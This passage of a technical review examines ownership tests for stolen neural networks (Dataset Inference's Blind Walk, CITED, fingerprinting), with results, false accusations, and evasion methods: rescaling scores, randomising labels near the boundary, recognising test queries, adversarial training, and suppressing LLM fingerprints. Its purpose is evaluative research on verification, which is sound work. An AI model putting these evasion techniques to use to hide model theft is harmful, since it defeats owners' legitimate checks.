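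The boundary is usually much farther away in a random direction than along the shortest route, so Blind Walk measures a typical distance, not the smallest one. This may be an advantage, because the smallest distance is tiny for nearly all images, including training images. Maini and colleagues suggest this as one reason Blind Walk often did better than the gradient search, despite using less information. They also mention that gradient searches can be numerically unstable.

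Testing 100 images took fewer than 30,000 queries, or about ten per walk, and would cost about $3 at Amazon's 2019 price. Privacy matters more to the owner than this cost, because each test reveals private images to the suspected thief.

### From distances to a verdict

The owner first measures distances on the original model, for private training images and for public images that it never saw. A small neural network, the confidence regressor, learns to turn each image's 30 distances into one score, low for private images and high for public ones. The owner then measures distances on the suspected copy, using equal numbers of private and public images, and gives them to the same regressor. The result is the score gap:

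Δμ = average score of public images − average score of private images

For a stolen model, the gap should be positive. A t-test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference between the two groups. Suppose the gap is 1 and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The p-value is then about 0.02 with ten images per group and about 0.0015 with twenty. The owner claims the model is stolen if the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.01, and otherwise treats the test as inconclusive.

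Maini and colleagues describe a p-value below 0.01 as 99% confidence. If the test's assumptions hold, it should flag at most 1% of independent models at this threshold. This doesn't mean that a flagged model has a 99% chance of being stolen, because that chance also depends on how likely theft was before the test.

Their published p-values may also look stronger than an owner's would. They ran each test 100 times on randomly drawn samples and combined the results using the harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the smallest values. If 99 runs gave 0.5 and one gave 10⁻⁶, the combined p-value would be about 10⁻⁴. An owner who reveals only ten private images can run the test only once, so has no other results to combine.

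### How well the test detected copies

The table gives approximate p-values for tests with ten private images. To make the extracted replicas, Maini and colleagues used the original model to label 500,000 other small photographs, chosen for their similarity to CIFAR-10, and trained a smaller network on the outputs.

| Model tested | CIFAR-10, gradients | CIFAR-10, Blind Walk | CIFAR-100, gradients | CIFAR-100, Blind Walk |
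|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original itself | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| The original after fine-tuning | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| New architecture trained on the stolen data | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Replica extracted from labels | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
| Replica extracted from probabilities | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
| Independent model | 1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1 |

Extraction through an API leaves a weaker trace than stealing the model or its data. For CIFAR-100 replicas, Blind Walk was inconclusive with ten private images. When the thief had trained the replica on the API's output probabilities, Blind Walk needed about 40 private images to reach the 1% significance level, and the gradient search needed about 20. In most other cases, fewer than 50 were enough.

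The test also worked on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. It even flagged a replica trained only on the original model's outputs for random noise, with a p-value of about 0.01. That replica classified 90.2% of test images correctly. On ImageNet, Maini and colleagues tested only models trained on the same dataset as the original, because extraction at that scale wasn't yet practical.

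### False accusations

An ownership test must also avoid accusing competitors who trained their own models. According to Szyller and colleagues, the independent model in the CIFAR experiments was trained on the same public images that the owner used for comparison. Those images would lie farther from its boundary than the owner's private ones, the reverse of the pattern that indicates a copy, so the model was unusually easy to recognise as independent.

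A more realistic competitor replaced the earlier one. The training images were split in half at random, the owner's model was trained on one half and the competitor's on the other, and Blind Walk was run with ten private images.

| Model | Trained on | CIFAR-10: score gap, p-value | CIFAR-100: score gap, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's | First half | 1.62, 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.80, 10⁻³⁰ |
| Competitor's | Second half | 1.14, 10⁻⁸ | 0.32, 10⁻² |
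| Original type of control | Public comparison images | −0.29, 0.46 | −0.37, 0.67 |

The test flagged the competitor's model as stolen on both datasets, although the two halves shared no images. Revealing more private images, up to 100, strengthened the false accusation.

A threshold strict enough to clear this competitor would probably also clear many stolen models. In the experiments of Maini and colleagues, replicas extracted from labels had Blind Walk score gaps of 1.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on CIFAR-100, both smaller than the competitor's. The comparison is rough, since the owner's model had twice as much training data in that work.

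Szyller and colleagues tried two changes to the regressor, but either would still lead to a false accusation against the CIFAR-10 competitor. Training the regressor on more images gave the competitor a score gap of 0.83 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. Using a larger network for the regressor gave a score gap of 0.84 and a p-value of 10⁻⁷.

One explanation for the problem is a theorem about ReLU networks. If two networks have the same structure and train on data from the same distribution, then with probability at least one half, their expected margins at any input differ by at most ε. A test based on margins can't tell the two networks apart if ε is small, but ε depends on the networks' weights and can be large. On CIFAR-100, the score gaps of the two models were 1.80 and 0.32, so in practice their margins weren't that similar.

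The theorem also doesn't explain why the regressor found a consistent gap for the competitor's model, which had seen neither the owner's private images nor the public ones. If both groups were random samples from the same collection, their distances to that model's boundary would follow the same distribution, and no regressor could find a consistent gap. The two groups must therefore have differed in some other way. The images or their preparation might differ between CIFAR's training and test sets, or some photographs in one half of the training set might closely resemble photographs in the other. Under this test, any such difference would wrongly count as evidence of theft.

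As a precaution, the owner could set aside a random part of the private collection before training and later use it in place of the public images. For a model that had seen neither the training images nor the set-aside images, the two groups would then differ only by chance. None of the experiments described here included this step, and the owner would have to give up some training data and reveal more private images.

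The SVHN results are more favourable to the test. Maini and colleagues trained a competitor's model on a separate set of "extra" SVHN images, and the test did not flag it as a copy (score gap −0.17, p-value 0.31). The replica extracted from labels was also trained on extra images, but with labels from the owner's model, and its score gap was 0.51. The difference suggests that answers from the owner's model do leave a trace in a replica.

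When the competitor added 30% of the owner's private training images to its own data, the test flagged the competitor's model with a p-value of 0.008. Flagging it is correct if the competitor stole those images. But Szyller and colleagues point out that two companies may buy data from the same vendor. If the vendor sold both of them some of the same records, the test could flag a model whose maker had paid for all its data.

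### Comparing answers close to the boundary

Dataset Inference measures how far private images lie from the suspected copy's boundary. CITED, Shen and colleagues' ownership test for graph neural networks, instead uses inputs close to the original's boundary. Good models tend to agree on clear cases whether or not one is a copy, so agreement there proves little. Independent models are more likely to disagree on borderline cases, while a copy should reproduce many of the original's predictions. For example, if two models classify the papers in a citation network by subject and agree on hundreds of borderline papers, that agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

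The owner chooses these inputs, called the signature, in two steps. A boundary score based on the top-two logit margin and entropy picks out the nodes that seem closest to the boundary. The owner then adds other nodes that resemble them, using three measures:

- how close a node's internal features are to those of the nearest boundary node with the same label
- how similar its class probabilities are to that node's, which Shen and colleagues call boundary thickness
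- how many of its neighbours in the graph have a different label

If the released code has the same apparent sign error as the printed boundary score, the experiments don't test the top-two margin as a way of finding boundary nodes. The formula for the second step also subtracts the highest neighbour score in the whole graph, which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every node.

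Shen and colleagues present the signature as an existing property of the original model, but in their appendices they describe fine-tuning the model on the signature nodes. An owner may therefore have to alter the model before releasing it.

The owner tests a suspected copy by querying it on the signature nodes. If the test compares labels, the match score is the share of these nodes that both models label the same. The test can instead compare embeddings, the lists of features that each model computes for a node before its final classification, but this requires access to them. It then uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to become the other. A small distance suggests copying.

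### How well CITED separated replicas from independent models

Shen and colleagues trained 15 replicas and 15 independent models for each test, using five network architectures. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen replica matches the original more closely than a randomly chosen independent model does, so guessing gives 50%. They compare their method with GrOVe, which also uses embeddings, and with three watermarking methods, which train the original to give planted answers to special inputs.

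| Dataset | CITED, embeddings | GrOVe, embeddings | CITED, labels | Best watermark, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100% | 73% | 94% | 50% |
| CiteSeer | 100% | 80% | 99.9% | 59% |
| PubMed | 100% | 58% | 99% | 49% |
| Amazon Photo | 100% | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Amazon Computers | 100% | 88% | 85% | 49% |
| Coauthor CS | 100% | 91% | 85% | 71% |
| Coauthor Physics | 100% | 99% | 85% | 57% |

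CITED separated replicas from independent models perfectly on all seven datasets when it used embeddings. When it used only labels, it did much better than the watermarks but still made mistakes. On Amazon Photo, an independent model matched the original more closely than a replica did in about a quarter of the pairs, so no threshold could catch every replica without also flagging an independent model.

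Two features of the set-up probably helped CITED. First, the simulated thief queried nodes from the same graph the owner used, and chose a fifth of them because the original model's predictions for them were uncertain. The owner picks signature nodes for much the same reason, so many replicas may have trained on the original's outputs for the nodes used in the test. A thief with a different graph would not have had those outputs. Second, the thief received logits even in the label-level tests, where only the owner was limited to labels, so the results don't measure how well CITED detects replicas extracted from hard labels.

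Shen and colleagues compared the three measures at the label level on Cora using ARUC, which averages performance over all possible thresholds. Boundary thickness alone scored 53.6%, close to the 54.9% for all three measures together. Closeness to the boundary nodes alone scored 42.0%, and neighbours' labels alone scored 16.4%.

Their theory offers little support for using borderline nodes. It treats a replica as the original with small random changes to its weights, and gives a lower limit on the probability that both predict the same class:

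1 − (C − 1) · exp(−γ² / 8s²)

Here C is the number of classes, γ is the gap between the original's top two logits, and s measures the size of the changes. With seven classes, the formula guarantees 95% agreement only if γ is more than about six times s. It guarantees nothing at the boundary, where γ is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the borderline cases that make up the signature. Also, a thief who trains a replica from scratch, perhaps with a different architecture, wouldn't end up with weights close to the original's.

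An owner who wants to use CITED also has to decide how much agreement is suspicious. AUC doesn't require a threshold. ARUC does, but Shen and colleagues first rescale the scores of all the models together, which an owner with a single suspected copy can't do. If a rival's model agrees with the original on 80% of the signature nodes, that could be strong evidence of theft or a normal result for an independent model. To find out, the owner would have to train several independent models on similar data and see how often they agree with the original. Training them would remove part of CITED's claimed advantage over GrOVe, which is that CITED doesn't need extra models.

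## Defeating ownership tests with distorted scores and shifted boundaries

When an owner checks incoming queries, the owner's server computes the class scores, so clients cannot alter them. An ownership test has to use whatever the suspect's API reports, and the operator can change the scores before sending them. The top-two margin can therefore be worthless in an ownership test even when it is sound evidence in a query check.

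### Rescaling the scores

The simplest distortion is to divide all the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

The table shows what an API would report for an input with logits (4, 2, 0).

| Temperature | Reported probabilities | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.20 |
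| 100 | 0.340, 0.333, 0.327 | 0.007 |

The predicted label is the same in every row. The input's distance to the decision boundary is also the same, because dividing two logits by the same T does not change where they are equal. The operator can choose T to put this input's margin almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and therefore above or below any threshold the owner has fixed.

The thief can rescale the scores without affecting customers who use only the labels, but customers who use the scores will notice. For example, a clinic that sends every scan scoring below 0.6 to a doctor would start sending this scan at a temperature of 4.

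### What the owner can still recover

An owner who receives all the probabilities can partly correct for temperature scaling. The logarithm of p₁/p₂ is the logit margin, which falls from 2 to 0.5 when the temperature rises from 1 to 4. The gap between the first and third logits falls from 4 to 1. The ratio of the two gaps is 0.5 at both temperatures, so a test based on ratios would give the same result. If the suspect's model is an exact copy, the owner will also find that every logit gap is a quarter of the original's, which is strong evidence of copying.

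A single temperature also keeps inputs in the same order when the owner ranks them by logit margin, but it can change their order by probability margin. For example, at a temperature of 1, an input with logits (4, 2, 0) has a probability margin of 0.750, larger than the 0.739 of an input with logits (2.25, 0, 0). At a temperature of 4, the margins become 0.199 and 0.201, which reverses the order.

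The operator can defeat all these repairs by using a different temperature for each input or by reporting 0.9 for the winning class every time. The scores then carry no information beyond the label.

Rounding does less harm because it moves each score by at most half a unit in the last decimal place, and so changes the margin by at most one unit. To one decimal place, the original scores become 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0, with a margin of 0.8. Rounding can create ties between an input's classes but can't reverse their order. It can, however, reverse which of two inputs has the smaller margin. An input with probabilities (0.551, 0.449, 0) has a smaller margin than one with (0.549, 0.351, 0.1), but to one decimal place their margins become 0.2 and 0.1. Rounding also turns small probabilities into zeros, which prevents the owner from recovering a logit gap by taking logarithms. It does much more damage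 after rescaling. At a temperature of 100, all three scores round to 0.3.

If the API reports only the top score, the owner can only narrow the margin to a range. With three classes and a top score of 0.51, the second score could be anything from 0.245 to 0.49, so the margin is between 0.02 and 0.265.

| What the owner measures | One temperature | Temperature varies by input | Rounding | Labels only |
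|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Order of the classes for one input | Unchanged | Unchanged | Ties possible | Only the top class known |
| Probability margin | Changed | Changed | Approximate | Unavailable |
| Order of inputs by logit margin | Unchanged | Can change | Can change, with ties and gaps | Unavailable |
| Distance found by watching labels | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

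The table assumes that the API still returns the correct label when rounded scores tie.

### Tests that rely on reported outputs

Some recent ownership tests do compare reported outputs with a fixed threshold. In *LiteGuard* (2026), the owner prepares a set of inputs, called fingerprints, and trains a small verifier for each one. Each verifier turns the suspect model's output into a number between 0 and 1, and the owner declares the model pirated if the average exceeds a threshold. Rescaled outputs could differ from all the outputs used to train the verifiers. This might bring the average below the threshold, depending on what the verifiers have learned, but there seems to be no published measurement of the effect. An owner could prepare for rescaling by training the verifiers on outputs at many temperatures.

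*Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes testing ownership with adversarial inputs designed to receive specified probabilities. If the owner designs an image to score 0.87 on the original model, an exact copy would report 0.51 with its softmax temperature set to 4. This drop follows from the arithmetic, but how often it would change the verdict depends on how much deviation the test tolerates.

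CITED, the ownership test for graph neural networks, has a similar weakness when it compares embeddings. An operator could double every number in the embeddings before reporting them, without changing the labels. The Wasserstein distance between an exact copy's embeddings and the original's would then rise from zero to the root-mean-square length of the embeddings. CITED separated replicas from independent models perfectly, but in tests where the embeddings were reported honestly. The owner could rescale both sets to a standard length before comparing them, but the operator could respond with a more complicated transformation.

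A court could settle the dispute by ordering access to the model itself. The owner could then use the gradient search of Maini and colleagues, whose result doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Someone would still have to check that the model handed over is the one behind the API. *FIT-Print* (2025) assumes that developers register their models and fingerprints in advance with a third-party verifier, so that timestamps can settle rival claims. It notes, however, that the law on this is not yet mature.

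### Testing with labels alone

An owner can avoid distorted scores by using only the predicted labels. Blind Walk does this by moving an image in a random direction until its predicted label changes. If the operator rescales or rounds the scores but keeps the labels, every walk therefore stops at the same step and the p-value doesn't change.

The same is true of tests that count matching labels, such as the one in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026). To make a fingerprint, the owner finds the smallest change to a starting input that alters its label, scales that change, and records the original model's label for the changed input. The owner declares a suspect model pirated if the share of matching labels reaches a threshold.

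The closest experimental evidence comes from membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about their training records, so some defences distort the scores while leaving the labels almost unchanged. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues call this confidence masking in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020). Their attack uses only the labels to estimate each record's distance to the decision boundary, and guesses that records far from the boundary were in the training data.

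On CIFAR-10, this attack did at least as well as one that used all the scores. MemGuard, which alters the scores but not the labels, barely changed the attack's accuracy. On non-image data, a simpler version that adds random noise to each record used 10,000 queries and came within four percentage points of the score-based attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, also concludes that hiding the scores may not give enough protection, because attacks that use only labels still work well.

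These models had small training sets, between 100 and 10,000 images in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, and overfitted them heavily. All the attacks became weaker as the training sets grew. An ownership test averages over many records, but the signal it averages may also be weaker for a well-trained model.

The only defences that meaningfully reduced the leakage were differentially private training and strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Both change the model. Similarly, a thief has to change either the labels or the boundary to defeat a label-only ownership test.

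### Changing labels near the boundary

A thief can use BDPL's method to randomise labels near the copy's boundary. At BDPL's main setting, an exact copy would return the true label for 53.5% of the fingerprints in the randomised zone. If the owner requires 70% of the labels to match, the copy will usually pass as independent.

An owner who knows how often independent models match the fingerprints would compare the 53.5% with that rate. If the rate is 30%, 53.5% is still suspicious, and a few dozen fingerprints should be enough to show it. If the rate is 50%, the owner needs about 540 fingerprints. An extraction attacker needs the same number of answers to determine one label under BDPL, because both have to average out the noise.

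Always returning the wrong label would reduce the matching rate to zero. A test that checks only for high rates would miss this, but an owner who also checked for unusually low rates would catch it, because independent models should agree with the original on at least some fingerprints.

If 20% of queries from the thief's customers fall in the zone, 9.3% of the answers they receive will be wrong. The thief can use a narrow zone when the fingerprints are very close to the boundary. If that zone contains only 2% of customers' queries, fewer than 1% of answers will be wrong.

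Blind Walk should be harder to mislead in this way, because it measures the distance to the boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and the zone's width is a tenth of an image's distance to it. The random labels begin nine-tenths of the way along the walk and end just after the crossing, so they change the recorded distance by no more than about a tenth. To hide the difference between private and public images, the thief would probably need a zone wide enough to contain many of them, which would also contain many customers' queries. These estimates follow from the geometry, and there seems to be no published test of Blind Walk against randomised labels.

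### Recognising the owner's queries

A thief would lose fewer customers by changing the labels only when the owner is testing. The thief's server computes its own scores for every query, so it can look for these tests with the same near-boundary checks that owners use against extraction.

The closest experiments concern a different kind of dishonesty, in which a provider paid to host a model may tamper with it. To check, the model's owner sends fingerprints, which are inputs whose labels are likely to change if the model is modified. The provider can evade this check by keeping an untouched copy, using it to answer queries it suspects are fingerprints, and answering all other queries with the modified model. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) shows that the property that makes fingerprints useful also lets the provider detect them.

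Let s_F be the average chance that tampering changes a fingerprint's label, and s_G the same chance for a genuine input. The provider can draw a modified model at random and flag every query to which it gives a different label from the original. This rule catches a share s_F of the fingerprints and wrongly flags a share s_G of the genuine inputs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on fingerprints and on genuine inputs, is

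(s_F + 1 − s_G) / 2 = (1 + Δ_T) / 2, where Δ_T = s_F − s_G

The more sensitive the fingerprints are compared with ordinary inputs, the better this detector works.

Hoque and colleagues also trained better detectors, which use a model's scores and internal features and sometimes simple image statistics. They tested five fingerprinting methods on nine combinations of network and image dataset. Several of the methods look for inputs near the decision boundary.

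| Method | How it chooses fingerprints | Sensitivity gap Δ_T | Caught, method known | False alarms | Caught, method left out of detector training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | Near steep boundaries | 0.42 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| IBSF | Where several classes nearly tie | 0.39 | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
| PublicCheck | Where an altered image just changes label | 0.22 | 98% | 1% | 54% |
| MiSentry | By disagreement with modified models | 0.14 | 96% | 5% | 66% |
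| SSF | By sensitivity to changes in the last layer | 0.06 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 98% |

The false alarms are for a provider who knows the method. The rate was 3% to 4% in the last column's tests.

When the provider knew the method and filtered the queries, all five needed more queries than ordinary images would have needed to reveal the same number of changed labels. Making the fingerprints harder to recognise also made them less sensitive or harder to generate.

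A thief in an ownership test would do the reverse of the dishonest provider, giving suspected fingerprints an answer that the original would not give. Each false alarm would then give a customer a wrong answer. A thief who has only an extracted replica would also have to compute the detector's features from the replica, since the original's internals aren't available. These experiments don't cover either difference, so the detection rates may not hold for a thief.

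Another reason Blind Walk may be easy to recognise is that it sends 30 series of increasingly noisy versions of a real photograph. CITED, by contrast, uses real nodes from the graph, so a thief who altered every answer near the boundary would also alter the answers to honest borderline cases.

Szyller and colleagues suggest that owners keep their test images secret by using oblivious inference, a cryptographic method that lets a server run its model on an input without seeing it. This would also stop the operator from identifying test queries by their content. However, the operator would have to install the software, which a thief has no reason to do.

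Recent work on language models has studied altered answers directly, but for ownership tests that don't use the decision boundary. Some owners fingerprint a model by training it to give a secret response to a secret prompt, then check whether a suspect model gives exactly that response. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that whoever hosts the suspect model can suppress the fingerprint by perturbing the output. Its attack is strengthened by exploiting the model's excessive confidence in the memorised response.

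*iSeal* (2025) is designed for such manipulation. A judge checks how similar the suspect's response is to the expected text, and an error-correcting code allows for some altered output. The judge also chooses a new text for each suspect, so that thieves can't share what they learn. An owner who reuses the same boundary fingerprints lacks this protection, because anyone who has been tested can store the queries and change the answers next time.

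### Moving the boundary by adversarial training

Szyller and colleagues found a way to defeat Dataset Inference without altering any answers. The thief retrains the copy using adversarial training, which makes its labels more resistant to the noise that Blind Walk adds, so the copy's boundary no longer shows the pattern the test detects.

The researchers gave the thief the owner's entire private training set, the case in which they expected evasion to be hardest. The thief used the same architecture and training settings as the owner and changed only the training images, altering each one to make the network misclassify it. No colour value changed by more than 10/255 of its range. The owner then ran Blind Walk with ten private images. The figures are averages over five runs.

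| Model | CIFAR-10: accuracy, score gap, p-value | CIFAR-100: accuracy, score gap, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's | 92%, 1.59, 10⁻²¹ | 73%, 1.58, 10⁻³¹ |
| Thief's, adversarially trained | 86%, 0.12, 0.15 | 60%, 0.11, 0.43 |

The test was inconclusive for both stolen models, although the thief had trained on all of the owner's private images. Evading the test raised the thief's error rate from 8% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and from 27% to 40% on CIFAR-100. A loss of 13 points could ruin a commercial product, though a loss of six might be acceptable in a cheaper one. Szyller and colleagues note that newer forms of adversarial training lose less accuracy. Some customers may also value a model that is harder to fool.

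One possible explanation was that adversarial training had pushed the boundary so far out that many walks reached the 50-step limit for private and public images alike. Szyller and colleagues therefore tried limits of 25, 100 and 200 steps. The p-values stayed between 0.08 and 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.39 and 0.50 on CIFAR-100, so longer walks didn't help. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 100 steps also made the results for an independent model more variable.

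The experiment doesn't show that adversarial training removes every trace of the private data. The owner's regressor had learned to recognise private images from their distances in an ordinarily trained model. In an adversarially trained model, private and other images may both have quite different distances, and the regressor could miss a difference that remains between them. Choquette-Choo and colleagues mention earlier work that found adversarially trained models can be more vulnerable to membership inference, at least when the attacker sees the scores. An owner could adversarially train a second model on the private data and fit another regressor to it, but Szyller and colleagues didn't try this.

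They argue that a thief who extracts a replica through the API could also train it adversarially, without the private data. A thief who has the complete model but not its training data could use the model's answers on other data to train an adversarially robust copy. This is plausible, especially since ordinary extraction already leaves a weaker trace than data theft, but they report results only for stolen data.

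False negatives are more serious given the false accusations found in the same work. The competitor who trained on separate CIFAR-10 images had a score gap of 1.14, while the thief who used all the private images and adversarial training had a gap of 0.12. On CIFAR-100 the gaps were 0.32 and 0.11. The owners' models in the two experiments were trained on different amounts of data, so the comparison is rough. Still, any threshold low enough to catch the thief would also have flagged the innocent competitor.

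### CITED under pruning, fine-tuning and noisy queries

Shen and colleagues tested whether CITED still recognises a replica that the thief has altered. In one test, the thief pruned the replica by removing 30% of its weights. In another, the thief fine-tuned the replica on new data. They also tested a thief who added Gaussian noise to the node features in the original extraction queries.

| Dataset | No alteration | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Noisy extraction queries |
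|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 89 | 88 | 77 | 84 |
| CiteSeer | 99.9 | 94 | 97 | 92 |
| PubMed | 99 | 89 | 91 | 89 |
| Amazon Photo | 91 | 83 | 81 | 83 |
| Amazon Computers | 88 | 84 | 85 | 82 |
| Coauthor CS | 98 | 56 | 67 | 54 |
| Coauthor Physics | 98 | 68 | 64 | 65 |

The published table doesn't name the measure, but the scores are probably AUC percentages, in which case 50 corresponds to guessing. The row for noisy queries has lost its label, which is inferred here from the order of the tests. Shen and colleagues describe the performance as degrading "slightly", particularly on the larger datasets. That is fair for the first five datasets but not for the two Coauthor ones, where scores fell from 98 to between 54 and 68. CITED beat the watermarking methods throughout, but its lowest score on Coauthor Physics was only two points above the best of them.

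Shen and colleagues also tested CITED with corrupted training data. They randomly changed between 10% and 90% of the original model's training labels and report that CITED remained reliable. This differs from a suspect changing the labels in its answers. To test class imbalance, they relabelled some of the nodes in the rarer classes as the most common class, and report that this made replicas easier to tell from independent models. At the label level on CiteSeer, however, the score was 0.18 when they relabelled 10% or 30% of these nodes, zero at 50%, and 0.95 at 70%, and they don't discuss the zero.

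None of these tests rescales the suspect's embeddings, randomises its labels or uses adversarial training. Rescaling scores does not affect CITED's label test, but no one has measured how well the test withstands the other two distortions.

Inputs close to the boundary help to identify copies, but their labels are the first to change when a thief modifies the copy. *IrisFP* (2026) tries to avoid this by placing fingerprints near the point where all the classes' regions meet while making their prediction margins as large as possible. It then makes slightly altered versions of each fingerprint that receive different labels, and compares the whole group's labels with the suspect model's answers. A larger margin should help a fingerprint survive small shifts in the boundary, but it does not protect against an operator who recognises the fingerprint and changes the answer.
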